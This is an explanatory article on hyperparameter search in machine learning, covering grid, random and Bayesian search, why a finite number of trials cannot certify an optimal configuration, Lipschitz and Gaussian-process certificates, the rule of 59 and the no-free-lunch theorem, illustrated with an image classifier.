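# Why hyperparameter search cannot guarantee the best configuration, and what heuristics do in non-convex training

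## Hyperparameters, training and the search for a good configuration

Hyperparameter optimisation, or tuning, is the search for good values of the settings that govern how a machine-learning model trains. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the network fits a set of examples. The hyperparameters must be chosen before training starts, and they include how large each adjustment should be, how strongly to keep the weights small, and how long to train. No formula gives the right values for a new task, so practitioners train the network several times with different values and keep the version that does best.

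The choice of hyperparameters can matter a good deal. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automatic search over the hyperparameters of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%.

As a much smaller example, suppose a network has to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries, and 60,000 correctly labelled photographs are available. Two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the weight decay, can vary, while everything else about the network stays fixed.

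### One loop inside another

Training begins from random weights and repeats one small step many thousands of times. At each step the computer takes a batch of training photographs and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. It also computes the gradient *g*, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. Then it moves the weights *w* the other way:

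w ← w − η (g + δw)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The weight decay δ shrinks every weight a little towards zero, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual photographs. In the formula, the weights *w* are parameters because training changes them at every step, while η and δ are hyperparameters because training has no rule for changing them. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights as an output of the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters as an input to it.

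Hyperparameter search runs as an outer loop around the training loop. A configuration λ = (η, δ) is one complete choice of hyperparameter values. Each round of the outer loop, called a trial, picks a configuration, trains a network from scratch with it, and measures a score. The configuration with the best measured score so far is called the incumbent, and the search returns it when the time or money runs out.

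The inner loop should not choose δ as well, because lowering the training loss is the wrong test for it. For plain gradient steps like these, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, and the easiest way to make that penalty small is to turn it off. Franceschi and colleagues show that, for a simple text classifier, minimising the training objective over weights and hyperparameters together always gives the weakest penalty that the search allows, whatever the training data, which defeats the purpose of having a penalty.

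The outer loop needs photographs that the inner loop has not seen. The owner might set aside 5,000 as validation data to score each trial and another 10,000 as test data, leaving 45,000 for training. The test data are used only after the search is over, to estimate how good the chosen network is. The two loops also usually use different measures. The owner cares about the error rate, the share of photographs that the network gets wrong, so the outer loop uses that. But the error rate changes in jumps as the weights change, which gives the inner loop no slope to follow, so the inner loop lowers a smooth substitute instead.

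Run the same configuration twice and the score will differ. The random initial weights differ, and so does the order in which the photographs arrive; a number called the seed fixes both. A search for good learning-rate schedules in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Median scores from one seed or three drifted visibly from a reference of 100 seeds, and it took about ten to come close. The sensible target is therefore an average over seeds, the objective

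f(λ) = E[score | λ]

where E stands for the expected value and the score, in the example, is the error rate on new photographs, so that lower is better. Nobody can observe f directly. A trial gives one noisy measurement of it, noisy because it uses a single seed and because 5,000 validation photographs are only a sample of all the photographs the network might meet.

No one has a usable formula for f either. To learn anything about its value at some λ, one has to train a network with that λ. Franceschi and colleagues put the time for a 50-layer image network on photographs of this kind at more than two hours on a rented cloud machine, which is why trials number only in the tens or hundreds.

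### Four things "the optimum" can mean

The "optimal configuration" may mean the best by any of four measures. The invented figures below show four configurations of the classifier. An epoch is one pass through the training photographs.

| Configuration | Learning rate | Weight decay | Training loss after 100 epochs | Validation error, one trial of 100 epochs | Expected error on new photographs, 100 epochs | Expected error on new photographs, 10 epochs |
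|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.00001 | **0.001** | 7.4% | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.012 | **6.0%** | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 6.3% | **6.1%** | 12.3% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 7.0% | 6.9% | **10.8%** |

A reaches the lowest training loss. By this measure, the optimum is the set of weights with the lowest possible loss, rather than a configuration, and a training run may not reach it. Ranking configurations by training loss mostly rewards memorising. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained image classifiers directly on the photographs meant for testing them, and every architecture reached 100% accuracy on those photographs. That accuracy is not evidence that the classifiers would perform well on new images.

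The search would return B because it has the best measured validation score, but its lead over C is small. On 5,000 photographs, B made 300 mistakes (6.0%) and C made 315 (6.3%), and the random choice of photographs alone would typically change such a count by about 17. A configuration that ranks first among many noisy scores also tends to look better than it is.

C has the lowest expected error on new photographs, f. Most people want the configuration with the lowest f in the whole search space, but no search computes it. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) describes the two approximations used instead. Nobody can evaluate the expected loss on data from the real distribution, so a search uses the average loss on a validation set. It can't minimise that average over the whole search space either, so it picks the configuration with the lowest average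 among those it tried.

The accuracy lost by choosing a configuration on validation data rather than new data can be small. In a search like the one in the example, Fregonara and colleagues drew 30 random configurations for each of eight image classifiers and repeated the search 30 times. They compared the configuration with the best validation score against the one with the best test score from the same pool. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average difference in test accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points, depending on the classifier. On a language task with only 2,767 examples in all, it was between 1.26 and 2.81 points. Both winners come from the same 30 configurations, so these differences don't include any accuracy lost by trying only 30 points in the search space.

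D is best if training has to stop after ten epochs. With a small learning rate, its error falls quickly at first and then levels off, and by epoch 100 both B and C have lower error. The objective therefore depends on the training budget, written f_b(λ) for *b* epochs, and the best configuration may differ between budgets. This affects people who tune on short runs to save money. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports tuning a large image model on runs of about a third of an epoch. Scoring each run by its lowest loss favoured configurations whose loss was low early and then got worse, so the search used the average of the last five measurements instead.

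C is the right choice for an owner who will train for a hundred epochs and then use the classifier on new photographs, but the search would select B. The difference here is 0.3 of a percentage point, which may not matter, but the owner sees only the validation column and cannot work out the difference from it.

### How a search picks the next trial

In grid search, the user lists a few values for each hyperparameter, say five learning rates (0.005, 0.016, 0.05, 0.16 and 0.5) and five weight decays, and the computer runs all 25 combinations. Every trial is chosen in advance, so the scores don't influence which combinations are tried. The method is easy to set up and to run on many machines at once, and Bergstra and Bengio consider it reliable with one or two hyperparameters. But the number of trials multiplies with each new hyperparameter. Six hyperparameters at five values each make 15,625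 combinations, which would take one machine about three and a half years at two hours each. A fixed number of trials therefore allows only a very coarse grid when there are many hyperparameters. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), 60 trials leave about two values for each of six hyperparameters.

Random search draws each configuration independently from a distribution over the search space, and the scores again have no influence on the next draw. In practice it usually does better than a grid, because generally only a few hyperparameters matter much for any one task. If weight decay hardly affects the classifier, the grid of 25 trials tests only five learning rates, each five times, while 25 random draws test 25 different ones. The owner need not know beforehand which hyperparameter matters. Bergstra and Bengio found that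 random search matched or beat grid search on neural networks in a small fraction of the computing time. On a harder problem with 32 hyperparameters, it equalled a careful mixture of grid search and expert judgement on four of seven data sets and beat it on one. One can also add trials at any time, or lose a few to a machine failure, without spoiling the design. However, random draws can leave parts of the space untested. If one cuts the square of learning rates and weight decays into four equal quarters, four random draws have only a 3 in 32 chance of landing in all four.

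Bayesian optimisation does use the scores. It starts with a handful of trials, often random ones, and fits a surrogate model to them, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. Near finished trials the uncertainty is small, and further away it grows, at least with the usual choice of surrogate, a Gaussian process. A second formula, the acquisition function, turns prediction and uncertainty into a single figure for how worthwhile a trial would be. A common one is the expected improvement,

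EI(λ) = E[max(c_min − C(λ), 0)]

where c_min is the lowest error measured so far and C(λ) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction at λ. The configuration with the highest value gets the next trial, its score goes into the data, and the computer fits the surrogate again.

Expected improvement can favour a candidate with a worse predicted error if the prediction is more uncertain. Suppose the incumbent's error is 6.0%. The surrogate predicts 6.2% for a candidate close to earlier trials, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.5% for a candidate in a region with no trials, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The first has almost no chance of beating 6.0%, and its expected improvement is about 0.001 percentage points. The second has an expected improvement of about 0.13 points, so the search tries it next. But if the surrogate's uncertainty is too small in some region, the search may never visit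 that region, and its trials elsewhere will not reveal the mistake.

Language models have recently begun to do the same job, using the record of past trials to propose the next one. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, gave several of them five trials on each of 30 research tasks, at roughly a tenth of the original training budget. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ended with a better configuration than it started with on 76.7% of the tasks, against 48.9% for random search and 40.0% for a Bayesian method. The scoring rule favors the language models, though, because it counts the last configuration rather than the best, and the last draw of a random search is on average no better than its first. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two approaches on a different task and found the opposite. Within a fixed search space, the classical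 methods consistently did better, and several of the language-model methods did worse than random search. It is too early to rank the two approaches in general.

### The search has settings too

All of these methods require researchers to make further choices before running them, starting with which hyperparameters to search. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends sorting hyperparameters into those whose effect researchers want to study, those they must tune to make the comparison fair, and those they will hold fixed. Franceschi and colleagues retell an example that shows how much this choice can matter. Dani Yogatama and colleagues tuned a logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, to classify product reviews. They included in the search the settings that determine how text is converted to numbers, which others had held fixed. Their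 model reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for a convolutional neural network.

The next step is to choose a range and a scale for each hyperparameter. In the example, the owner might allow learning rates from 0.005 to 0.5 and weight decays from 0.00001 to 0.01. If learning rates were drawn evenly on an ordinary scale, about 91% of them would lie above 0.05. On a logarithmic scale, half would. A logarithmic scale is normally better for quantities whose useful values span several powers of ten, and Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, recommend starting with one for any positive hyperparameter. They add that narrower ranges speed up the search but "still must contain the optimum". This advice is sound, but nobody can check whether the ranges contain the optimum by searching only inside them. If the best learning rate for the classifier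 is 0.8, every trial in the example will miss it.

The number of trials is also a setting, and it can change a scientific conclusion. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models obey a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of its training data. With 4 configurations per model size, they could see no law. With 16, the law was still too blurred to estimate. With 64, it was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A researcher who stopped at 16, which would not have been unusual, could have reported in good faith that small models follow no such law.

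Suppose the owner of the photographs has made these choices sensibly and run 30 trials. The owner now has noisy measurements at 30 of the infinitely many points in the square, and an incumbent, the configuration with the lowest measured error. What can the owner conclude from these trials about the configurations that nobody tried?

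## Why a finite number of trials cannot certify an optimum

The owner can conclude very little about the untried configurations without assuming something about how the error varies between configurations. The incumbent has a measured error of 6.0%, but the 30 scores are compatible with some untried configuration having an error of 5.9%, or of 2%. Neither more trials nor a better rule for choosing them would rule out a better untried configuration.

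Suppose for now that a trial returns the objective f(λ) exactly, with no noise from the seed or the choice of validation photographs. Noise only makes it harder for the owner to certify an optimum.

### Certificates, limits and quantiles

The regret of a search is the gap between the objective at the configuration it returns and the lowest value of the objective anywhere in the search space. A certificate is a number ξ, computed from the trials and from stated assumptions, that the regret cannot exceed:

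f(λ̂) − min f ≤ ξ

where λ̂ is the incumbent. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, require the inequality to hold for every function that the assumptions allow, since the person running the search cannot tell which of them is the real one. An owner with a certificate of 0.1 percentage points knows that no configuration in the search space would lower the error by more than that, and can stop. In some fields this is a practical requirement. Bachoc and colleagues mention a calculation in nuclear engineering whose output measures how hazardous an arrangement of material is. There, a safety authority may want a proven bound on the worst arrangement, and the worst one found so far is not enough.

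Certifying that the best configuration found is optimal requires an upper bound on its error and a lower bound on the error of every untried configuration. Trials provide only the upper bound, however many are run.

Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee. Suppose that f is continuous and that the trials, if continued forever, would come arbitrarily close to every point of the search space. Then the error is within 0.1 points of the lowest throughout some region around the best configuration, and a trial eventually lands in that region. Žilinskas gives this eventual dense coverage as the reason an algorithm converges on a broad class of functions. Random search has this property with probability one, and so does a grid that someone keeps refining. But the number of trials needed depends on the width of the region, which nobody knows. Any 30 trials could begin a convergent sequence,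 so convergence doesn't help an owner who stops at 30.

For any f, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 59 independent random draws is among the best 5% of the configurations that the sampler produces. This quantile guarantee bounds the rank of the best draw, but that draw's regret may still be large.

### Two functions with the same scores

The argument against certificates from trials alone compares two functions that no search could have told apart. It has four premises.

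1. The owner has the scores of finitely many configurations and no other information about f.
2. The search computes everything it does from those scores: the next configuration to try, the final incumbent, and any certificate. It may also use random numbers, which do not depend on f.
3. For any function f and any finite set of configurations, there is a second function g that equals f on the whole set and is lower somewhere else.
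4. The owner's assumptions do not rule out g.

The search would therefore have run the same trials on g as on f, received the same scores, and returned the same incumbent with the same certificate. The certificate must hold for both functions, so it can't be smaller than the incumbent's regret under g.

For the photograph classifier, we can say roughly where g might dip. If we put both hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale and rescale each range to run from 0 to 1, the search space is a unit square. If we divide it into 36 equal boxes, each covers a factor of about 2.2 in learning rate and 3.2 in weight decay, and thirty trials leave at least six boxes empty. Suppose g equals f everywhere except in one empty box, where it falls to 2%. The incumbent's regret under g is then at least 4 percentage points. Since g could also fall to 0%, the smallest upper bound on regret that the trials can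 certify is 6 points. The owner already had that bound, because an error rate cannot be negative.

Premises 1 and 2 hold for grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation. A language model that proposes trials also brings outside knowledge about learning rates, but in this argument that knowledge counts as an assumption about f, which someone would have to state and defend. Premise 3 is elementary, and it still holds for some stronger kinds of search. Measuring the slope of f at each trial does not help, because g can match f in a small neighbourhood of every trial. Assuming that f is smooth does not help either, because a smooth dip can be arbitrarily narrow. If the trials are drawn at random, no dip can be placed where the search is sure to miss it, but the search will probably miss a dip that is narrow enough. For example, 30 draws have a 97% chance of all missing a dip that takes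 up a thousandth of the sampling distribution.

That leaves premise 4. To get a useful certificate, the owner must assume something that rules out functions like g. The assumption must be quantitative, because a continuous, smooth function can still have an arbitrarily narrow dip.

### Putting a limit on steepness

The simplest such assumption is that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between configurations:

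|f(λ) − f(λ′)| ≤ L‖λ − λ′‖

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. Each of the d hyperparameters is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance ‖λ − λ′‖ is the largest difference between λ and λ′ in any one hyperparameter. If the score is an error rate written as a fraction, L = 2 means that moving one hyperparameter by a hundredth of its range changes the error by at most two percentage points.

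With this assumption a plain grid yields a certificate. Divide every range into p equal parts, which cuts the search space into pᵈ boxes, and run one trial at the centre of each. The best configuration lies in one of the boxes, at most 1/(2p) from its centre, so the trial at that centre has a score at most L/(2p) above the minimum. The incumbent is at least as good as that trial. To certify a regret of ε, the owner therefore needs L/(2p) ≤ ε, or p = L/(2ε), and the number of trials is

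N = (L / 2ε)ᵈ

*Topics in Convex Optimisation* (Fawzi, 2019) proves nearly the same bound for a grid that includes the edges of the space, which adds 2 to the number in the brackets.

No other method can guarantee the same accuracy for every Lipschitz function with many fewer trials. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves this by imagining an opponent, a "resisting oracle", who gives every trial the same score and chooses the function only after the search stops. If there are fewer than pᵈ trials, at least one box is empty. The opponent then chooses the function that is flat everywhere except in that box, where it slopes down as steeply as L permits to a depth of L/(2p) at the centre. Every score is correct for this function, but the search has missed its minimum by L/(2p). Fawzi's version of the proof makes the boxes slightly larger, so that the dip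 is clearly deeper than ε, and gives a lower bound of about (L/3ε)ᵈ trials.

In the worst case, an evenly spaced grid is the best possible design for certifying an optimum. A certificate depends on the largest gap between trials, and random draws leave larger gaps than a grid does. Random search still usually finds better configurations than a grid, but finding a good configuration is a different task from certifying an optimum.

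For L = 2 and a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), L/(2ε) is 100. The last column assumes two hours per trial on one machine.

| Hyperparameters (d) | Trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 days |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2.3 million years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ years |

The grid of 25 trials in the photograph example runs from one end of each range to the other, so some points of the square are an eighth of the range away from the nearest trial. With L = 2, the grid argument gives a certificate of 25 percentage points, much worse than the 6 points the owner already has without it. A certificate of one point from these trials would require L to be at most 0.08, meaning that the error could change by no more than 8 points over the whole range of a hyperparameter. That is hard to believe of a learning rate. If the top of its range is high enough to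 stop the network from learning, the error there is about 90%, the same as for random guesses among ten equally common classes.

The owner also needs a value for L, which the trials can't provide. The steepest slope between any two trials can serve as an estimate, but it is only a lower bound on L, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, discuss several methods that use such estimates. One, called AdaLIPO, tosses a biased coin before each trial to decide whether to use its current estimate or try a random point that may improve it. Such methods can search well, but Bouttier and colleagues point out that none can stop by itself and guarantee a result within a given tolerance ε, because the trials could miss a tall, narrow spike between them. de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz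 (2023), in *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-order Optimization*, say that adapting to unknown smoothness is "in a way incompatible with the certificate requirement".

Choosing a very large L to be safe increases the number of trials in proportion to Lᵈ, so doubling L requires 4 times as many trials with two hyperparameters and 1,024 times as many with ten.

### Trying every configuration

One could object that this limit doesn't apply on a computer, where every number has finitely many digits. The search space is then finite, and trying every configuration certifies the best one without any assumption about steepness.

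A computer can represent only finitely many configurations, so in principle one could try them all, but there are far too many. In the common 32-bit format there are about 56 million learning rates between 0.005 and 0.5 and about 84 million weight decays between 0.00001 and 0.01, which makes nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ configurations. Using coarser values doesn't help much once there are more hyperparameters. With 14 hyperparameters and ten values for each, there are 10¹⁴ configurations. At five minutes a trial, which is fast for a neural network, trying them all would take one machine about 950 million years, and a million machines 950 years. A partial search can't certify an optimum either if the scores of different configurations can be entirely unrelated, because even a single untried configuration could be much better than the rest.

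One can always make the search space small enough to test every configuration in it. If the search space is defined as a grid of 25 combinations, running all 25 certainly identifies the best of them, as long as the scores are exact. But this gives no information about a learning rate between two of the grid's values.

### When the function is easier than the worst case

A better objection is that nobody designs real objectives to frustrate the search, as Nesterov's opponent does, and most Lipschitz functions are not flat with a single hidden dip. On an ordinary function, bad scores rule out whole regions, so the search can concentrate on the rest.

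S. A. Piyavskii and Bruno Shubert published an algorithm in 1972 that does this. If a trial at λᵢ gave the score yᵢ, the Lipschitz bound implies that the score at any other λ is at least yᵢ − L‖λ − λᵢ‖, a cone that falls away from the trial in every direction. Each trial adds a cone, and the highest cone at each point gives the best lower bound on f that the trials and L permit. With one hyperparameter, the bound is a sawtooth with its peaks at the trials. The algorithm runs the next trial at the lowest point of the bound, which is either a good configuration or a place where little is known about f. The certificate at any moment is the incumbent's score minus the lowest value of the bound.

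Bouttier and colleagues show that the algorithm does not need the full Lipschitz assumption. The score only has to rise by at most L per unit of distance from the best configuration. It may jump elsewhere, which is useful for training runs that fail abruptly beyond some learning rate.

Fewer trials are needed where the error is high, as a calculation with one hyperparameter shows. Suppose again that L = 2, and that the owner wants to certify that an incumbent with an error of 6% is within one percentage point of the best. The owner then has to show that no learning rate gives an error below 5%. If two neighbouring trials are a distance h apart and both have the error y, the lowest value the bound allows between them is y − Lh/2, which here is y − h. If both trials gave 30%, h can be as large as 0.25, so those two trials rule out an error below 5% across a quarter of the range. If both gave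 6%, h can be no more than 0.01.

Bachoc and colleagues turned this into a general result. The number of trials that the best possible method needs to certify a regret of ε on a particular function f is nearly proportional to

∫ dλ / (f(λ) − min f + ε)ᵈ

where the integral runs over the whole search space. The result holds up to constants that depend on L and d and a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu had proved an upper bound of this form for one hyperparameter in 1991 and thought it would be difficult to extend.

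In the one-dimensional example, the integral is 100 if f is flat, the same as for the grid. If the error rises linearly from a minimum of 6% in the middle of the range to 56% at both ends, the integral is about 8. If it rises quadratically to 31% at the ends, the integral is about 27. Both are substantial savings over 100.

The shape of the minimum matters even more with more hyperparameters. Bouttier and colleagues find that for a sharp, cone-shaped minimum, the number of trials grows only like log(1/ε) for any d. For a quadratic minimum, which is more realistic because smooth functions normally have one, it grows like (1/ε)^(d/2). With ten hyperparameters and ε = 0.01, this gives 10¹⁰ trials, compared with 10²⁰ in the worst case. At two hours a trial, that is still more than two million years, before including constants that also grow exponentially with d.

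The objection is partly right, because worst cases overstate the number of trials needed, sometimes enormously. But with more than a few hyperparameters, even ordinary functions require an infeasible number of trials.

Bachoc and colleagues' result also implies that certifying a minimum can take far more trials than finding it. On a constant function, a single trial finds the minimum, because every configuration is a minimum. Certifying it takes about (L/ε)ᵈ trials, because the owner has to rule out a hidden dip everywhere. The same applies to hyperparameters that hardly matter. If weight decay has almost no effect on the classifier, good configurations are easy to find, which helps random search. But with one value of L for all hyperparameters, the owner must still check every stretch of the weight-decay range near the best learning rates. The owner can avoid these checks only by assuming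 beforehand that weight decay has little effect, and the certificate then depends on that assumption too.

Bachoc and colleagues prove that their lower bound on the number of trials needed for a certificate applies even to someone who knows f and could reach the best configuration in one trial. This is because a valid certificate must hold for every function that agrees with the trials and respects L. The exception is when L is exactly the steepest slope of f, in which case two trials are enough for one specially shaped function with two or more hyperparameters. Bachoc and colleagues remark that it is hard to think of a case where someone knows that slope exactly but does not know the function.

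The computation needed to choose the trials is a smaller problem. To find the lowest point of all the cones, the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm has to solve a geometric problem that becomes very slow as d grows. Bachoc and colleagues analyse a simpler method that divides the search space into cells, runs a trial at the centre of each, and always splits the cell that could contain the lowest score. It needs about as many trials as Piyavskii–Shubert, up to a constant factor, and its own computing time after n trials is about n log n, which is negligible compared with training networks.

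Noise matters more because detecting a difference of ε between two noisy averages takes a number of repeats proportional to 1/ε². Bouttier and colleagues' bounds therefore grow by a factor of about 1/ε² when the noise is random. Noisy scores can also mislead by chance, so a certificate can only guarantee that the regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is a risk the owner chooses in advance. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz describe this condition as the statistical analogue of a certificate, and they prove a bound on how many noisy trials are enough to meet it when the owner has a value for L.

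### The guarantee behind random search

Random search has a guarantee that doesn't depend on how steep the objective is or how many hyperparameters there are. With 59 independent draws, the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the sampling distribution is just over 95%. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) call this the "rule of 59" in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*. A single draw misses the best 5% with probability 0.95, so T independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95ᵀ, which first falls below 0.05 at T = 59. A 95% chance of a draw in the best 1% requires 299 draws, and for the best 0.1% it requires about 3,000.

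The guarantee is correct and often useful. It requires so few trials because it concerns a configuration's rank among the others. Suppose that the best 5% of the sampler's configurations have errors of 6.3% or less. Running 59 trials then gives a 95% chance of finding one of them, whether the lowest error in the search space is 6.2% or 1%. If one is found, the regret is at most 0.1 percentage points in the first case but may be over 5 in the second.

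The difference between rank and regret tends to grow with the number of hyperparameters. If the really good configurations fill a box that covers a fifth of each hyperparameter's range, then with two hyperparameters the box takes up 4% of the space, and 59 draws have a 91% chance of hitting it. With ten, the box takes up about one ten-millionth of the space, and a 95% chance of hitting it would require 29 million draws. The rule of 59 still holds in the larger space, but the best 5% it refers to lies almost entirely outside the box.

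The percentages also depend on the sampling distribution, which the owner chose. Nishihara and colleagues stress that the guarantee is relative to this distribution and that nothing guarantees the distribution is a good one. Suppose that good learning rates lie between 0.005 and 0.01. If the owner draws evenly on a linear scale from 0.005 to 0.5, about 1% of the draws are good, and 59 draws have a 45% chance of including a good one. On a logarithmic scale, 15% are good, and 59 draws are almost certain to include one. The rule of 59 applies equally to both searches, and would still apply if the range contained no good learning rates.

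Nishihara and colleagues proved that no rule can reliably learn which sampling distribution is best during a search. With K candidate distributions, taking turns among them requires at most K times as many draws as using the best one throughout. They showed that for every cleverer rule there are distributions on which, at arbitrarily long horizons, it also needs about K times as many draws. Earlier work had found rules that do better, but only by assuming something about the shape of the distributions.

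With noisy scores, the search may also pass over the draw in the best 5%, just as it would return B instead of C in the photograph example.

### The no-free-lunch theorem is a separate matter

People discussing the limits of search often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns averages over many problems, and people often use it to support claims it doesn't prove.

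Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give an exact statement. Let X be a finite set of configurations and Y a finite set of possible scores, and consider every function f from X to Y. Let a and b be any two search algorithms that never try the same configuration twice, and let c be any measure of performance that depends only on the sequence of scores, such as the lowest score so far. Then for every number of trials m and every value k,

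Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Here Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of scores that algorithm a gets in m trials on f, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side is therefore the number of functions on which an algorithm gets the scores k. This number is the same for any two algorithms, so their average performance is also the same if every function has equal weight.

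The theorem holds because it weights all functions equally. If all functions from X to Y are equally likely, the scores of different configurations are independent, so the scores already seen don't help predict the rest. Suppose there are four configurations, exactly one of them is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Finding it takes 2.5 trials on average, whatever order one tries them in. In general, with n good configurations among |X|, the average is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) for every algorithm. For a six-hyperparameter grid with 15,625 combinations and a single best one, the average is 7,813 trials.

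The standard criticism is that real problems don't come from such an average. A later, sharper version of the theorem says that when averaging with equal weights over a smaller set of functions, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that whenever the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling the same scores among the configurations. Igel and Toussaint point out that few of the possible sets have this property. With four configurations and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets do, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the numbers of configurations and possible scores grow.

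Counting sets is weak evidence by itself, because machine learning problems are not chosen by drawing sets of functions at random. Igel and Toussaint give a stronger argument, based on the idea that some configurations are neighbours. If no function in a set has the worst score right next to the best, shuffling a function's scores can put the two side by side and produce a function outside the set. So even a mild limit on steepness breaks the condition, and some algorithms can then be better than others on average. The objective of a neural network very probably satisfies some such limit. A learning rate of 0.1001 should give nearly the same expected error as 0.1, and evidence from tuning experiments also supports this.

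This criticism is valid against the no-free-lunch theorem but not against the argument about certificates, which does not involve averaging over functions or assigning them probabilities. It requires only two functions that agree on all the trials and are both consistent with the owner's assumptions. For example, the Lipschitz functions with L = 2 are not closed under permutation, so some search methods can do better than others on them. Yet certifying a regret of one percentage point on a flat function still takes about 100 trials with one hyperparameter and about 10²⁰ with ten.

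Certifying an optimum requires an assumption about how regular the objective is, strong enough to exclude the functions that would make the certificate false. A value for the Lipschitz constant L is one such assumption, and the Gaussian process used in Bayesian optimisation, with its settings fixed, is another. The general claim that real problems are regular is not specific enough.

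## What can be certified once assumptions are added

If the owner of the photograph classifier fixes the Gaussian process's settings before Bayesian optimisation starts, the process gives a bound on how good an untried configuration can be, which can be used to decide when to stop. Most work on such stopping rules maximises a score, so expected accuracy, a(λ) = 1 − f(λ), is easier to use here. The owner's incumbent has a measured accuracy of 94.0%.

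### An upper bound on accuracy

A Gaussian process treats the accuracies of all configurations as random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. Its kernel k(λ, λ′) gives the covariance between the accuracies of two configurations, which falls with the distance between them. In the squared exponential kernel, the correlation at distance p is exp(−p²/2l²), where the length scale l sets how far a trial's influence reaches. Matérn kernels have a second parameter, ν, and allow rougher functions when ν is small.

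After some trials with measured accuracies y, the process gives every configuration a mean and a variance:

μ(λ) = m + k(λ)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(λ) = k(λ, λ) − k(λ)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(λ)

Here m is the accuracy the owner expects before any trials, K holds the kernel values between pairs of trials, k(λ) holds those between λ and each trial, and s² is the noise variance.

Suppose the owner expects accuracies of about 90%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a noiseless first trial scores 94%. A configuration about half a length scale away has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, so its predicted mean is 93.6% and its standard deviation is 1.7 points. A configuration a little over two length scales away has a correlation of 0.1, so its predicted mean is 90.4% and its standard deviation is almost 4 points. Two standard deviations above the mean is 97.1% for the near configuration and 98.4%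 for the far one, so the far one is harder to rule out even though its mean is lower.

The highest such value in the whole search space is

U = sup [μ(λ) + βσ(λ)]

where β is the number of standard deviations. If the true accuracy is below μ + βσ everywhere, no configuration can be better than U. The owner also needs a lower bound ℓ on the incumbent's true accuracy, which has to allow for the luck involved in having the best of many noisy scores. The regret is then at most U − ℓ, and the owner can stop as soon as ℓ ≥ U − ε. With ℓ = 93.6% and U = 94.5%, for example, the regret is at most 0.9 points.

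For a single configuration chosen in advance, β = 2 leaves a 2.3% chance that the accuracy is above the limit. But the limit has to hold for all configurations at once and after every trial, because the owner will stop whenever the results look good. The standard solution, used in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026), is to cover the space with a fine grid and divide the permitted risk among all grid points and trials. In one of the paper's examples, with four hyperparameters and a total risk of 10%, β is 10.2 at trial 20 and 13.0 at trial 500.

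The search method GP-UCB runs each trial at the configuration where μ + βσ is highest. The best accuracy is at most μ + βσ at that configuration, and the configuration's own accuracy is at least μ − βσ. Its regret is therefore at most 2βσ, plus 1/t² at trial t to allow for gaps in the grid. Wang and colleagues tighten this bound, mainly by requiring the lower limit to hold only at the configuration of the current trial. In the example, this reduces the multiplier for the lower limit from 10.2 to 3.8. Across their test problems, the new bound was typically 36% smaller than the old one. The search stops when the new bound falls below ε, and the configuration it has just tried is then within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

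### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues' proof needs three assumptions about the objective and the trials.

1. The objective is a random draw from a Gaussian process, and the owner knows its kernel.
2. Very steep draws are rare, and the owner knows constants that say how rare.
3. The noise in each trial is normal and independent of the noise in the others, with the same known variance everywhere.

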